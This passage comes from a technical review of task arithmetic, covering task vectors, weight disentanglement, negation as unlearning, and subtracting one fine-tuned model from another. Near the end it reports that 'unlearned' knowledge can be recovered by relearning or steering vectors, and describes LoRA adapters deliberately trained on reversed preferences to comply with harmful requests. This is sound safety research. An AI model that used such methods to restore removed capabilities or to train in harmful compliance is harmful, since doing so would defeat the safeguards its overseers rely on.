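| Amazon, base | 90.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Amazon, large | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The analogy helped in all six cases, but only by 0.1 to 1.9 points. There was little to gain because a classifier trained on one site's reviews already did well on the other's. The researchers also tuned separate strengths for the sentiment vector and the bracket, so this wasn't a strict test of the parallelogram. In a harder test, using photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, analogies raised accuracy on the missing category by 3.4 points on average, about as much as training on a hundred labelled images of it.

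### Weight disentanglement

Adding one task's vector has little effect on the other tasks. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are close to orthogonal and speculated that this limits interference. The largest cosine similarities were between similar tasks, such as the two that involve digit recognition.

Orthogonality isn't enough to prevent interference, though. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs θ₁a(x) + θ₂b(x), where a and b are fixed functions of the input x. If task 1 changes only θ₁ and task 2 changes only θ₂, their task vectors are orthogonal. But adding the first vector still changes the output on any task 2 input where a(x) isn't zero. To rule out interference, we need to know which inputs a change in the weights affects.

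Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, turn this into a definition. Let θ₀ be the pre-trained weights and D_t the set of inputs that belong to task t, with no input in two sets. A network f has weight disentanglement if, for all strengths α₁, α₂, … within some range,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) when x is in D_t,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets.

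So on each task's inputs, only that task's vector has any effect, and everywhere else the model behaves as it did before. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this the only necessary condition for task arithmetic. This is true, but only because they define task arithmetic by the same equations. What makes the definition useful is that one can measure how far a real network departs from it. For two tasks, their disentanglement error is

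ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σ_t P[ f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ],

where the sum runs over the two tasks and P is the probability for an input x drawn from task t. In other words, it counts how often the second vector changes the model's prediction on the first task's inputs, and vice versa.

In CLIP, the error is small near the pre-trained weights and grows when the strengths exceed 1. Negation seems to follow the same pattern. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports a fine-grained sweep of λ on image models. Up to λ = 1, performance on the removed task drops steeply while performance on two control tasks stays almost flat. Past λ = 1, performance on all three tasks falls together as the edit degrades the whole model.

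The definition suits image tasks, because each task has its own images. It is harder to apply to a trait like toxicity. Almost any prompt can have a polite or a rude continuation, so there is no obvious set of inputs to which a toxicity vector's effects should be limited.

Pre-training seems to make the weights separable. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised networks of one CLIP architecture on the same eight tasks, the separate models averaged 48.5%. Adding the sum of their task vectors to the untrained network raised its score only from 5.3% to 5.5%.

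### Training in the tangent space

A popular explanation for task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network is practically linear in them. One can then replace it with its linear approximation around the pre-trained weights,

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f lists how much the output changes for a small change in each weight. The output is still a complicated function of the picture x, but the effects of several task vectors now add up exactly.

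To test the explanation, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put ordinary task vectors into this linearised model. If fine-tuning were really linear, nothing much should have changed. But accuracy on single tasks dropped considerably, and so did the accuracy of sums. Ordinary task vectors therefore do rely on non-linear effects. The surprise was that negation *improved*. So the researchers went a step further and fine-tuned the linearised model from the start, which they call fine-tuning in the tangent space. For ViT-L/14 they report:

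| Method | Sum of eight vectors | Negation: target | Negation: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 64.4% | 64.4% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 18.0% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary vectors, linearised model | 75.2% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Fine-tuning in the tangent space | 88.5% | 7.9% | 72.5% |

Linearity alone can't explain the improvement. The model with two weights above is perfectly linear in them and its tasks still interfere. The same can happen in a linearised network, and its kernel shows how. The neural tangent kernel compares the gradients for two inputs,

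k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀),

and so measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. After the linearised model has trained on examples x₁, x₂, …, its output for any input x has changed by

Σ βᵢk(xᵢ, x),

where the β's are numbers that depend on the training. If x is a picture from a different task, this sum is only zero if the kernel values vanish or happen to cancel.

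Every function a kernel can learn is a combination of its eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns over the inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that if a task uses only eigenfunctions that are zero outside its own inputs, training on it can't disturb another task. This localisation isn't always necessary, because contributions from several eigenfunctions may cancel. They also found that the eigenfunctions used by a CLIP model trained on satellite images were much stronger on those images than on pictures of cars, which is consistent with localisation.

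### Building localisation into training

Training in the tangent space doesn't enforce localisation; it benefits from whatever localisation the pre-trained network already has. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, try to enforce it. In a linearised model, task t leaves another task alone if

τ_t·∇f(x; θ₀) = 0

for every input x of the other task. Unfortunately, checking this requires data from all the other tasks, which someone who fine-tunes a model on private data doesn't have.

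The TaLoS method avoids the problem by fine-tuning only the weights to which the model's output is least sensitive and freezing the other 90% to 99%. The gradient is close to zero for the weights it changes, so the dot product of the gradient and the task vector is small whatever the task vector contains. TaLoS estimates each weight's sensitivity from its average squared gradient on the task's own data. This only works if weights that are insensitive on one task are also insensitive on the others. Deleting the 10% of weights that were least sensitive on one task did not reduce the models' accuracy on any of the tasks, which supports this assumption.

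In the smallest CLIP model, ViT-B/32, the sum of eight TaLoS vectors scored 79.7%, compared with 76.7% for tangent-space fine-tuning and 71.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. In ViT-L/14, TaLoS performed about the same as tangent-space fine-tuning on both addition and negation. TaLoS was more clearly ahead on speed. A training step in ViT-B/32 took 0.16 seconds, compared with 0.70 for tangent-space fine-tuning and 0.37 for ordinary fine-tuning.

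Negation was much weaker in language models. In T5-Large, ordinary negation reduced accuracy on the target tasks only from 51.7% to 41.5%, and TaLoS reduced it to 37.2%. Interference between tasks probably isn't the reason, because when Iurada and colleagues tested each fine-tuned T5 model on the other tasks, every training method had left performance on those tasks largely unchanged.

### Provable conditions

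The theory so far concerns linearised models, but most people fine-tune ordinary, non-linear ones. *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves when task arithmetic works in a non-linear transformer with one layer and one attention head.

Each of their tasks has a unit vector μ as its pattern, and each input is a list of tokens. The label is +1 if the input contains more copies of μ than of −μ, and −1 if it contains fewer. The remaining tokens are orthogonal to μ and don't affect the label. The relation between two tasks is measured by α = μ₁·μ₂. The tasks are aligned if α is positive, contradictory if it is negative and irrelevant to each other if it is zero.

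Li and colleagues study the model θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂ and ask which λ makes it good at both tasks, and which makes it good at task 1 but bad at task 2:

| Tasks | Good at both | Good at task 1, bad at task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (α = 0) | λ ≥ 1 + β | λ ≤ 0 |
| Aligned (α > 0) | λ ≥ 1 − α + β | Only if α is well below 1, with λ between 0 and a small constant |
| Contradictory (α < 0) | No suitable λ | λ negative, but above a limit of order −1/α² |

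Here β is a small number that depends on the training, and the error on task 1 may grow with |λ|β, so λ can't be arbitrarily large in either direction. If two tasks are aligned, τ₁ already helps with task 2, so less of τ₂ is needed, but it is also harder to damage task 2 without damaging task 1.

For analogies and other new tasks, Li and colleagues assume that the known tasks have orthogonal patterns and that the new task's pattern has overlaps γ₁, γ₂, … with them. The model θ₀ + Σλᵢτᵢ is good at the new task if Σλᵢγᵢ and Σλᵢγᵢ² both exceed 1 by some margin and no single λᵢ is too large. These conditions don't cover a plain analogy, where the λ's are 1, 1 and −1. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with orthogonal unit vectors add up to at most 1, so Σλᵢγᵢ² can't exceed 1 unless the task vectors are scaled up. Plain analogies may still work, because the conditions are sufficient but not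 necessary. In their experiment, Li and colleagues lower the threshold from 1 to 0.2, arguing that real classifiers may need a smaller margin than the theory assumes.

The theorem's notion of unlearning also differs from what people usually mean by forgetting. In the table, λ = 0 counts as successful unlearning for irrelevant tasks, but a model with λ = 0 has never learned task 2. The fine-tuning in the proof starts from random weights, so there is no earlier capability to remove. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that adding real task vectors fails in this same setting. The theorem does establish that subtracting τ₂ needn't harm task 1.

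Li and colleagues test the conditions on coloured digits, which the model has to classify as odd or even. In task 1, 95% of the odd digits are red and 95% of the even ones are green. In the contradictory task 2, the colours are swapped. Subtracting task 2's vector left 94.2% accuracy on task 1 and 5.0% on task 2. They count this as unlearning, but a model that used only colour would score 95% and 5%. When colour carried no information in task 2, the edited model scored 95.0% on task 1 and 50.3% on task 2, again about what colour alone would give. The edit may have made the model rely on colour without affecting its ability to recognise digits.

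In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. They then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book and measured how closely the model's continuations matched each text. The match fell by 37% for the first Harry Potter book, by 35% for the second and by 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The subtraction therefore damaged the sequel almost as much as the intended book, as the theory predicts for aligned tasks. This would be a problem for anyone who wanted to remove only one book.

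### Does negation remove a capability or suppress it?

Papers on negation often describe the result as forgetting or unlearning, but a low score can also occur when the model still has the capability but no longer uses it properly.

Two of the results above suggest that negation is more likely to suppress the model's original computation than to erase it, although neither experiment was designed to tell the two apart. After negation, ViT-L/14 classified only 2.7% of handwritten digits correctly. With ten digits, answers unrelated to the images would be right about 10% of the time, so the model must still distinguish the digits to some extent to be wrong so consistently. TaLoS leaves at least 90% of the weights unchanged, including those that matter most to the output, and still lowers accuracy on the target tasks to 11%.

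Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tested negation more directly, in simulated robots. They used a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and that had learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer. From it they subtracted the task vector of a model trained on one of the skills. At λ = 1, there were three kinds of outcome:

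- For five skills, success on the target fell to 15% or less, while the other skills kept 58% of their original success rate on average.
- Three skills resisted, and two of them still succeeded every time.
- For two skills, the target failed but so did everything else.

They then chose the best strength for each of the first five skills and tested the edited models from new starting positions. The target skill failed in all 20 attempts each time, so the suppression generalised well. But the other skills kept only 52% of their success on average (range 4% to 78%), and every edit seriously harmed at least one of them. Subtracting two vectors reduced success on the control skills to 10%, and subtracting three or more left the robot unable to do anything.

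The cosines between the task vectors did not predict which skills would survive. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) makes this less surprising. It proves an upper limit on how much negating one task can harm another. If no two task vectors have a cosine above ε, the limit is proportional to 3/2 + ε, so even going from identical directions to orthogonal ones would lower the limit by only 40%. The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that fine-tuning moves the weights very little.

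Wang and colleagues also retrained an edited model on the skill it had lost. The skill came back quickly, which they describe as consistent with "behavioral masking", meaning that the edit had hidden the skill. They tested only one skill, so the result is merely suggestive.

Fast relearning is also weak evidence of suppression unless recovery is faster or more complete than in a model that never learned the class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied relearning attacks to image classifiers that had been retrained from scratch without the class in question, so they had no suppressed knowledge of it. One attack still brought accuracy on the missing class to between 20% and 89% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A network with good general features can learn a new class very quickly.

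The evidence of suppression is stronger for other unlearning methods. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned language models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered much of the information a language model had forgotten through gradient ascent without retraining it, by adding a steering vector to its activations. Scores ranged from 42% in German to 81% in Chinese. One vector can hardly contain the answers to many different questions, so the answers were probably still in the weights. Neither result is about negation, but there is no obvious reason why negation should erase more thoroughly. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that fine-tuning a language model on harmful text and negating the resulting task vector does not remove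 all of the model's harmful knowledge.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that negation is less likely to overshoot than gradient ascent. Gradient ascent can keep increasing the error without limit, whereas a task vector comes from ordinary training, which converges. The paper acknowledges, though, that the damage from negation builds up over repeated requests. *CATA* (2026) says that forgotten knowledge may also re-emerge when someone asks the model to forget something else. To address this, it keeps all the earlier task vectors, reduces each one to its largest entries, and combines them again for every new request.

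Other methods try to reduce noise in the task vector. *NegMerge* (2024) fine-tunes several models on the same data with different settings and keeps only the task vector entries that have the same sign in all of them. The idea is that entries whose sign changes reflect accidents of training, which correspond to the noise term of the additive model.

The best evidence that subtraction can really remove something comes from experiments that target what a model learned from a known set of training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) takes models trained on partly mislabelled data, estimates a task vector for the mislabelling from a stand-in dataset with the same kind of errors, and subtracts it. Two such vectors, made with different random errors, pointed in similar directions, so the vector seems to represent the mislabelling in general rather than the particular wrong labels.

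Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, go further and compare their edited models with models retrained without the unwanted data. They start from the weight change τ_m that a model underwent when it learned everything, and look for the part τ_F that belongs to the class it should forget. In each layer they choose τ_F so that it

- accounts for what τ_m does along the main directions of the unwanted class's activations,
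- has little effect along the main directions of the other classes' activations,
- and stays small.

The edited model's weights are the starting weights plus τ_m − ατ_F, where α again sets the strength of the subtraction. On image classifiers, this model came close to the retrained one. A membership inference test, which tries to guess from a model's outputs whether it has seen an example in training, found no more trace of the unwanted images in the edited model than in the retrained one. This is much better evidence of removal than a low score. But Tang and colleagues say the method can't remove a random selection of individual images, because these have no directions of their own to subtract. Their test on a language model is only preliminary.

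In *Unmerge*, the target of subtraction is a model that one could have trained, so the result can be compared with it. When Ilharco and colleagues subtract a digit-reading vector from CLIP, they move beyond the pre-trained model, which had already learned to read digits. The corresponding comparison would be with a CLIP model pre-trained without digits, which would be very expensive to make. Until someone makes one, "suppression" is the safer word for what negation does to a capability from pre-training.

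## Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes unrelated to the concept. A toxicity vector also contains the format and usual topics of online comments, as well as effects of the training method, and negating the vector subtracts all of this. To isolate the toxicity, one can fine-tune a second copy of the same base model on non-toxic comments and subtract its weights from those of the model trained on toxic comments.

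Write τ₊ for the task vector of the model with the concept and τ₋ for that of the model without it. The base cancels exactly:

θ₊ − θ₋ = (θ_pre + τ₊) − (θ_pre + τ₋) = τ₊ − τ₋.

In the additive model, τ₊ = s + a + n₊ and τ₋ = s + b + n₋, so subtracting one from the other also cancels s, which is now whatever both rounds of fine-tuning taught. The bracketed term in the Yelp analogy was a difference of this kind.

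### What has to match

The shared part cancels only if both runs learned it equally well and stored it in the same place. If the runs start from different base models, the difference between those models stays in the result, and it may be much larger than either task vector. If one run is longer or has a higher learning rate, some of the shared part remains.

With LoRA, the random seed matters too, because it sets the starting values of A in the update BA. The first training step changes only B, because B starts at zero and the gradient for A is multiplied by B. If A stays close to its starting values after that, the seed largely determines which input directions the update can use. At rank 8 in a model of width 3,072, two random sets of eight directions hardly overlap. Two runs with different seeds could then learn the same behavior through nearly orthogonal update matrices, and subtracting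 one from the other would cancel very little.

Using the same seed and order of examples in both runs also makes their random variation similar, so part of the noise becomes part of s and cancels. But this can hide how much the direction depends on the seed, which only repeating the runs with another seed would show.

The training text is probably the hardest thing to match. Toxic comments tend to be about different subjects from polite ones, so the difference between the two models also reflects the difference in subject. Ideally, the two datasets would be paired like CrowS-Pairs, which has sentences such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, applies subtraction to writing style, using the difference between models trained on contrasting styles.

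A close match can also cancel something that the researcher wanted to keep. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tuned one LoRA model to refuse requests and another to comply, with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. It then added the difference to the original model and compared the result with its own method, which edits only a selected circuit. When both edited models refused harmful requests equally often, the one with the plain difference almost always refused more harmless requests. If both LoRA models trained on the same harmful requests, this happened because the harmfulness of the requests was part of s and cancelled, so the difference promoted refusal without limiting it to harmful requests.

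### Extraction before subtraction

In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. They trained an "expert" with LoRA on ordinary instructions and answers, and an "anti-expert" on the same instructions with untruthful answers that ChatGPT wrote. They didn't want to subtract all of the anti-expert, because it still wrote fluently.

Suppose that the expert's task vector is s + e and the anti-expert's is s + a, where s is the general ability to follow instructions. Subtracting the anti-expert from the expert at strength λ gives

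(1 − λ)s + e − λa.

At λ = 1, none of the general ability from fine-tuning is left. In practice, the model's text became repetitive above λ = 0.6. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the model at λ = 0.6 chose the tortoise and kept repeating its reasons.

Hu and colleagues' method handles each row of each weight change separately. Let v be a row of the expert's change, w the same row of the anti-expert's change, and v̂ and ŵ their unit vectors.

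1. Add v̂ and ŵ. The direction of the sum lies halfway between the rows and stands for general ability.
2. Project w onto this direction and subtract the projection from w. The remainder, Ext(w), stands for the defect.
3. Replace the expert's row v with v − λExt(w).

This is closer to an ordinary subtraction than it looks. We can write ŵ as ½(ŵ + v̂) + ½(ŵ − v̂), and for unit vectors these two parts are orthogonal. Therefore

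Ext(w) = ½|w|(ŵ − v̂).

If the two rows have the same length, the new row is v + (λ/2)(v − w). It contains s exactly once for any λ, which explains why the text stayed fluent even at λ = 2. However, the method can always find a direction halfway between two rows, even if they are orthogonal and have nothing in common. In that case, it still treats half of w's squared length as general ability.

For toxicity, Hu and colleagues used an anti-expert trained on toxic replies. They tried both kinds of edit with two sets of ordinary instructions, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM:

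| Model | Alpaca: truthful | Alpaca: toxic | WizardLM: truthful | WizardLM: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31.3% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 14.5% |
| Direct subtraction, best λ | 32.3% | 10.0% | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Extraction, λ = 1 | 33.7% | 9.0% | 24.7% | 13.5% |
| Extraction, best λ | 34.6% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 10.5% |

The gains in truthfulness are small and nearly disappear with WizardLM. The toxicity test had only 200 instructions, so the drop from 10% to 6% is a difference of eight replies. The method also scored slightly lower than direct subtraction on judging whether summaries were accurate. When Hu and colleagues removed both defects, the result depended on which one they removed first.

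The datasets were not perfectly matched either. GPT-4 wrote the ordinary answers in Alpaca-GPT4 and ChatGPT wrote the untruthful ones, so the difference may also include differences in style between GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The toxic anti-expert was trained on entirely different instructions.

### Filtering by principal component

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, combine a second fine-tune with a filter. The filter uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix W into ordered pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size. To reduce toxicity, they

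1. fine-tune the base on non-toxic comments, which gives a task vector τ_N,
2. decompose each weight matrix of the resulting model into W = UΣVᵀ,
3. fine-tune the base on toxic comments, and write each weight change ΔW in the new coordinates as S = UᵀΔWV,
4. set every entry of S below 3% of the largest to zero, and convert back to get a filtered task vector τ̃_T.

Each entry of S measures how much the toxic training changed the link between one input direction and one output direction of W. Gao and colleagues conjecture that small changes reflect general knowledge, which the model already had, and that large ones reflect the toxicity. The edited model is θ_pre + τ_N − λτ̃_T.

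Without the filter, this is just one fine-tune minus a multiple of another. The results for OPT-1.3B, a language model, at λ = 0.6 show how much each ingredient contributes:

| Edit | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| Filtered toxic vector subtracted | 1.5% | 16.6 |
| Non-toxic vector added, toxic vector subtracted | 1.0% | 12.7 |
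| Non-toxic vector added, filtered toxic vector subtracted | 0.0% | 12.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the second fine-tune. The filter adds very little to it and gives no improvement on its own. This may be because, under the additive model, plain negation leaves −0.6s, which pushes the model away from ordinary comments, while adding the non-toxic vector leaves s − 0.6s = 0.4s, a mild version of ordinary fine-tuning. However, the comparison lacks a model with only the non-toxic vector added, and Ilharco and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic comments already removed much of its toxicity.

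Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce stereotypes in GPT-2 with CrowS-Pairs. They describe the result as "context + men − women", but they used λ = 2. Before filtering, that gives

(context + men) − 2(context + women) = men − 2 women − context,

so the context doesn't cancel. This may be why the second fine-tune hardly helped here. The share of cases in which the largest GPT-2 preferred a gender stereotype fell from 68.7% to 62.7% with plain negation, 63.0% with the unfiltered difference and 62.6% with the filtered one (50% would mean no preference). For race, the filter made the result slightly worse.

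In a third experiment, they made GPT-Neo forget passages from its pre-training data, without a second fine-tune. The model could originally complete 44.7% of the passages exactly. This fell to 3.8% with plain negation and 4.4% with the filtered version.

### Comparing a task vector with a pool

A matched partner isn't always available. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, use a pool of other task vectors from the same base instead, and split each vector into a part that it shares with the pool and a part that is unique to it. For each weight matrix, they

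1. decompose the weight change Wᵢ of every model and build Pᵢ = UᵢUᵢᵀ, which projects onto the outputs that Wᵢ can produce,
2. multiply these projections together, so that a direction which all the weight changes can produce comes through unchanged, with an eigenvalue (stretching factor) of 1,
3. keep the directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 as the shared subspace,
4. project Wᵢ onto this subspace to get its shared part, and subtract that from Wᵢ to get the unique part.

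For two models, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between a direction in one model's outputs and its closest match in the other's, so 0.85 allows an angle of about 23 degrees. For three or more, the product of the projections is generally not symmetric, and only an eigenvalue of 1 has such a clear meaning. The method also assumes that each Wᵢ can produce only some output directions. Square matrices of full rank can produce all of them, so every direction would count as shared. One therefore has to discard small singular values first, and the formulas don't specify how many.

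Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on toxic text and compared it with models for subjects such as physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire. (They mention seven such models but list ten.) They then subtracted either the whole toxic vector or its unique part. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are tests of toxicity, so lower is better, and the control tasks cover mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge:

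| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2–34.7 |

This is a large improvement. The paper's "47%" reduction is the drop in points on ToxiGen, which is 59% of the starting value. But the result is sensitive to the settings. Performance on the control tasks fell the most with a pool of just two chat models. It also fell when the threshold was too high, because shared directions counted as unique. At a threshold of 0.8, some of the toxicity counted as shared and stayed in the model.

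Discarding the part that task vectors share isn't always right, because that part can help with a new task. For each of ten image tasks, Damirchi and colleagues tried to improve performance by combining the task vectors from the other nine. Average accuracy was 58.3% with whole vectors, 55.3% with only the unique parts and 61.5% with only the shared parts.

Using shared parts as additional vectors also raised the average accuracy of a model for eight image tasks from 69.0% to 73.6%, though its accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.3% to 88.5%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the shared parts of all 28 pairs of tasks add coefficients to tune.

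In image generation, the shared part can be harmful because adding four style vectors adds it four times. When Damirchi and colleagues mixed three animation styles with pixel art, the images deteriorated and the pixelated look disappeared. In the examples they show, mixing only the unique parts preserved all the styles.

### Training on the difference

The methods so far subtract after training. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, build the subtraction into the training of a diffusion model, a model that makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step it predicts the noise ε in the picture, given a prompt. To make an age slider, they train a single LoRA so that the new prediction for "person" becomes

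ε(person) + η[ε(old person) − ε(young person)],

where η sets the strength of the change. All three predictions come from the same frozen model looking at the same noisy picture, so there is no second run to match. After training, multiplying the LoRA by a positive number makes people older and multiplying it by a negative number makes them younger.

A single pair of prompts can still introduce a confound. If the model tends to draw old people as members of one race, the slider changes race along with age. Gandikota and colleagues therefore compute the contrast separately for each race and add the results, so race cancels within each pair. This method only removes confounds that someone has already identified.

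Concept Sliders also trains sliders on pairs of pictures, such as the same face with small and large eyes. The LoRA learns to reproduce the first picture when applied with a negative sign and the second when applied with a positive sign. At the start of training, anything that would help with both pictures pushes the LoRA in opposite directions and cancels, so the subtraction happens at every training step.

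The eye-size slider enlarged eyes by 175%, compared with 184% in the training pairs. Two earlier methods for teaching a model a new visual concept enlarged them by 97% and 81% and changed the rest of the picture much more. Gandikota and colleagues also compared text-based sliders for four concepts with an editing method called Prompt-to-Prompt. The sliders moved the pictures further towards the target description for three concepts and about equally far for the fourth, and changed the original less for all four. The pictures stay similar to the originals partly because the researchers switch the slider on only after the first few steps, when the layout is largely fixed.

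*LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses a similar idea to turn the lights in a picture on and off. It runs the model with the same LoRA at strengths +s and −s and extracts the direction between the two outputs, which cancels any side effect that is the same for both signs.

### Does the objective leave its own direction?

If the difference between two fine-tunes represents what they were trained to do, then models trained for the same purpose should lie on the same side of it. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this on 38 LoRA weight changes, or adapters, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

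- Ten "healthy" adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The answers were the preferred ones in a dataset of human judgments.
- Eight came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Paul reversed the preferences, so these adapters learned to favour harmful answers.
- Six came from DPO with preferences about helpfulness reversed.
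- Ten came from activation differences that Paul converted directly into LoRA matrices, without training. Six targeted refusal and four sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).
- Four were DPO adapters from an earlier pilot.

The two main DPO groups had the same seed, learning rate and other settings, and were trained for between 50 and 2,000 steps. Paul applied principal component analysis to the DPO adapters, which finds the directions along which they vary most, in descending order. The first component accounted for 20.6% of the variance and separated the two objectives perfectly, but had almost no correlation with the number of training steps (−0.06). The second component was correlated with training steps (0.59) but barely separated the objectives. Paul had expected the first component to correlate with training steps and the second to separate the objectives.

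This analysis covers 14 adapters according to the method section and 18 according to the results section. Including the four pilot adapters would explain the difference, and Paul's reported p-values are consistent with 18. With 18 adapters there are at most 17 components, so each would account for about 6% of the variance if it were spread evenly. The first component accounts for about a fifth, more than three times that share.

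It is also doubtful that this component represents only the objective. It may partly represent the subject matter, because the harmlessness and helpfulness preferences come from different parts of the dataset, with different prompts. The adapters within each main DPO group are also far from independent. They share a seed and 200 training examples, so they are close to a single run stopped at different times. The longest runs went through those examples 80 times. Paul's result would be much stronger if the component separated adapters trained with new seeds and new examples.

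Paul also trained classifiers on features of the weight changes, such as their size, the spread of their singular values and the cosine between their main output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. All six comparisons between pairs of groups had an AUC of 1.00, but the test sets had only two to five adapters per group. When Paul used only the changes to the attention layers' value matrices to tell the two DPO objectives apart, the AUC was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 1.00.

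A classifier trained to distinguish DPO adapters from healthy ones then scored 0.00 on the adapters made from activation differences, giving every one of them a lower "drift" score than every DPO adapter. Paul concludes that the two methods change the weights in opposite directions, but this doesn't follow, because an adapter orthogonal to the DPO direction would also score lower than the DPO adapters. Showing that the directions are opposite would require the new adapters to score below the healthy ones.

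A simpler explanation is that the classifier had learned to recognise DPO. All the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and all the "drifted" ones from DPO, so the training method separated the groups just as well as the harm did. Adapters trained with DPO on the original, unreversed preferences would have been the right control.

Paul acknowledges that the converted adapters were also broken. Models using them produced incoherent text at every strength. One automatic judge classified this text as unsafe, but GPT-4o found no harmful answers among 300. The classifier may therefore have failed more because of a faulty conversion than because of any general difference between methods.

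The link to behaviour is more convincing for models trained to favour harmful answers. They complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy models, and their compliance rose with training before levelling off. Models with reversed helpfulness preferences complied with 15.3%. Across 24 adapters, the drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance, but this mostly reflects the gap between the healthy and DPO groups.

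All these results come from one independent researcher and one small model. Paul fixed the hypotheses in advance, which makes the surprising order of the components more credible, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

### What the training scheme leaves in the weights

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ even more than Paul's methods do. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes its own solutions and a program rewards the correct ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, measured the share of weights that each scheme leaves practically unchanged in openly available models:

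| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.8%, 12.1%, 60.4% | 70.3%, 70.9%, 75.7%, 77.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 2.3%, 3.2%, 21.8% | 46.5%, 76.7%, 85.7% |

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, while more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning left 86% of the weights unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model.

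The 60.4% and 46.5% in the table are exceptions to the pattern, and the models also differ in data, learning rate and length of training. Part of the effect may be due to rounding. Wu and colleagues compare weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so a change of less than about 0.4% of a weight can disappear. Many of the "unchanged" weights may therefore have changed very little. If so, the training scheme would still be responsible for the effect, but through the size of its steps rather than which weights it changes.

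Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also seem to favour different weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) calls weights "principal" if they matter most to the leading singular directions of the pre-trained matrices. Supervised fine-tuning tends to change these directions. Reinforcement learning went badly when it could update only the principal weights. With the principal and large weights frozen instead, training the remaining 70% or so followed nearly the same course as ordinary reinforcement learning and reached nearly the same final accuracy.

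Suppose someone trains an honest model with reinforcement learning and a dishonest one with supervised fine-tuning, then subtracts the second from the first. If the supervised update is ten times as long as the reinforcement learning update and orthogonal to it, the difference has a cosine similarity of 10/√101 ≈ 0.995 with the negated supervised update. The difference would look almost the same whatever the honest model had learned. Adding it to a model might reduce dishonesty, since it reverses the dishonest training, but most of it could consist of format, style and other effects of supervised fine-tuning. A classifier trained on such differences would recognise the training methods and could miss the concept entirely.

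Using reinforcement learning for both models removes this problem but may create another. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning from the same base, and found that their updates were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer. If that is typical, s is small compared with the part of each update specific to its run, so subtracting a second run cancels little and adds its own noise. However, the models came from different developers, and runs with matched data and seeds might produce more similar updates.

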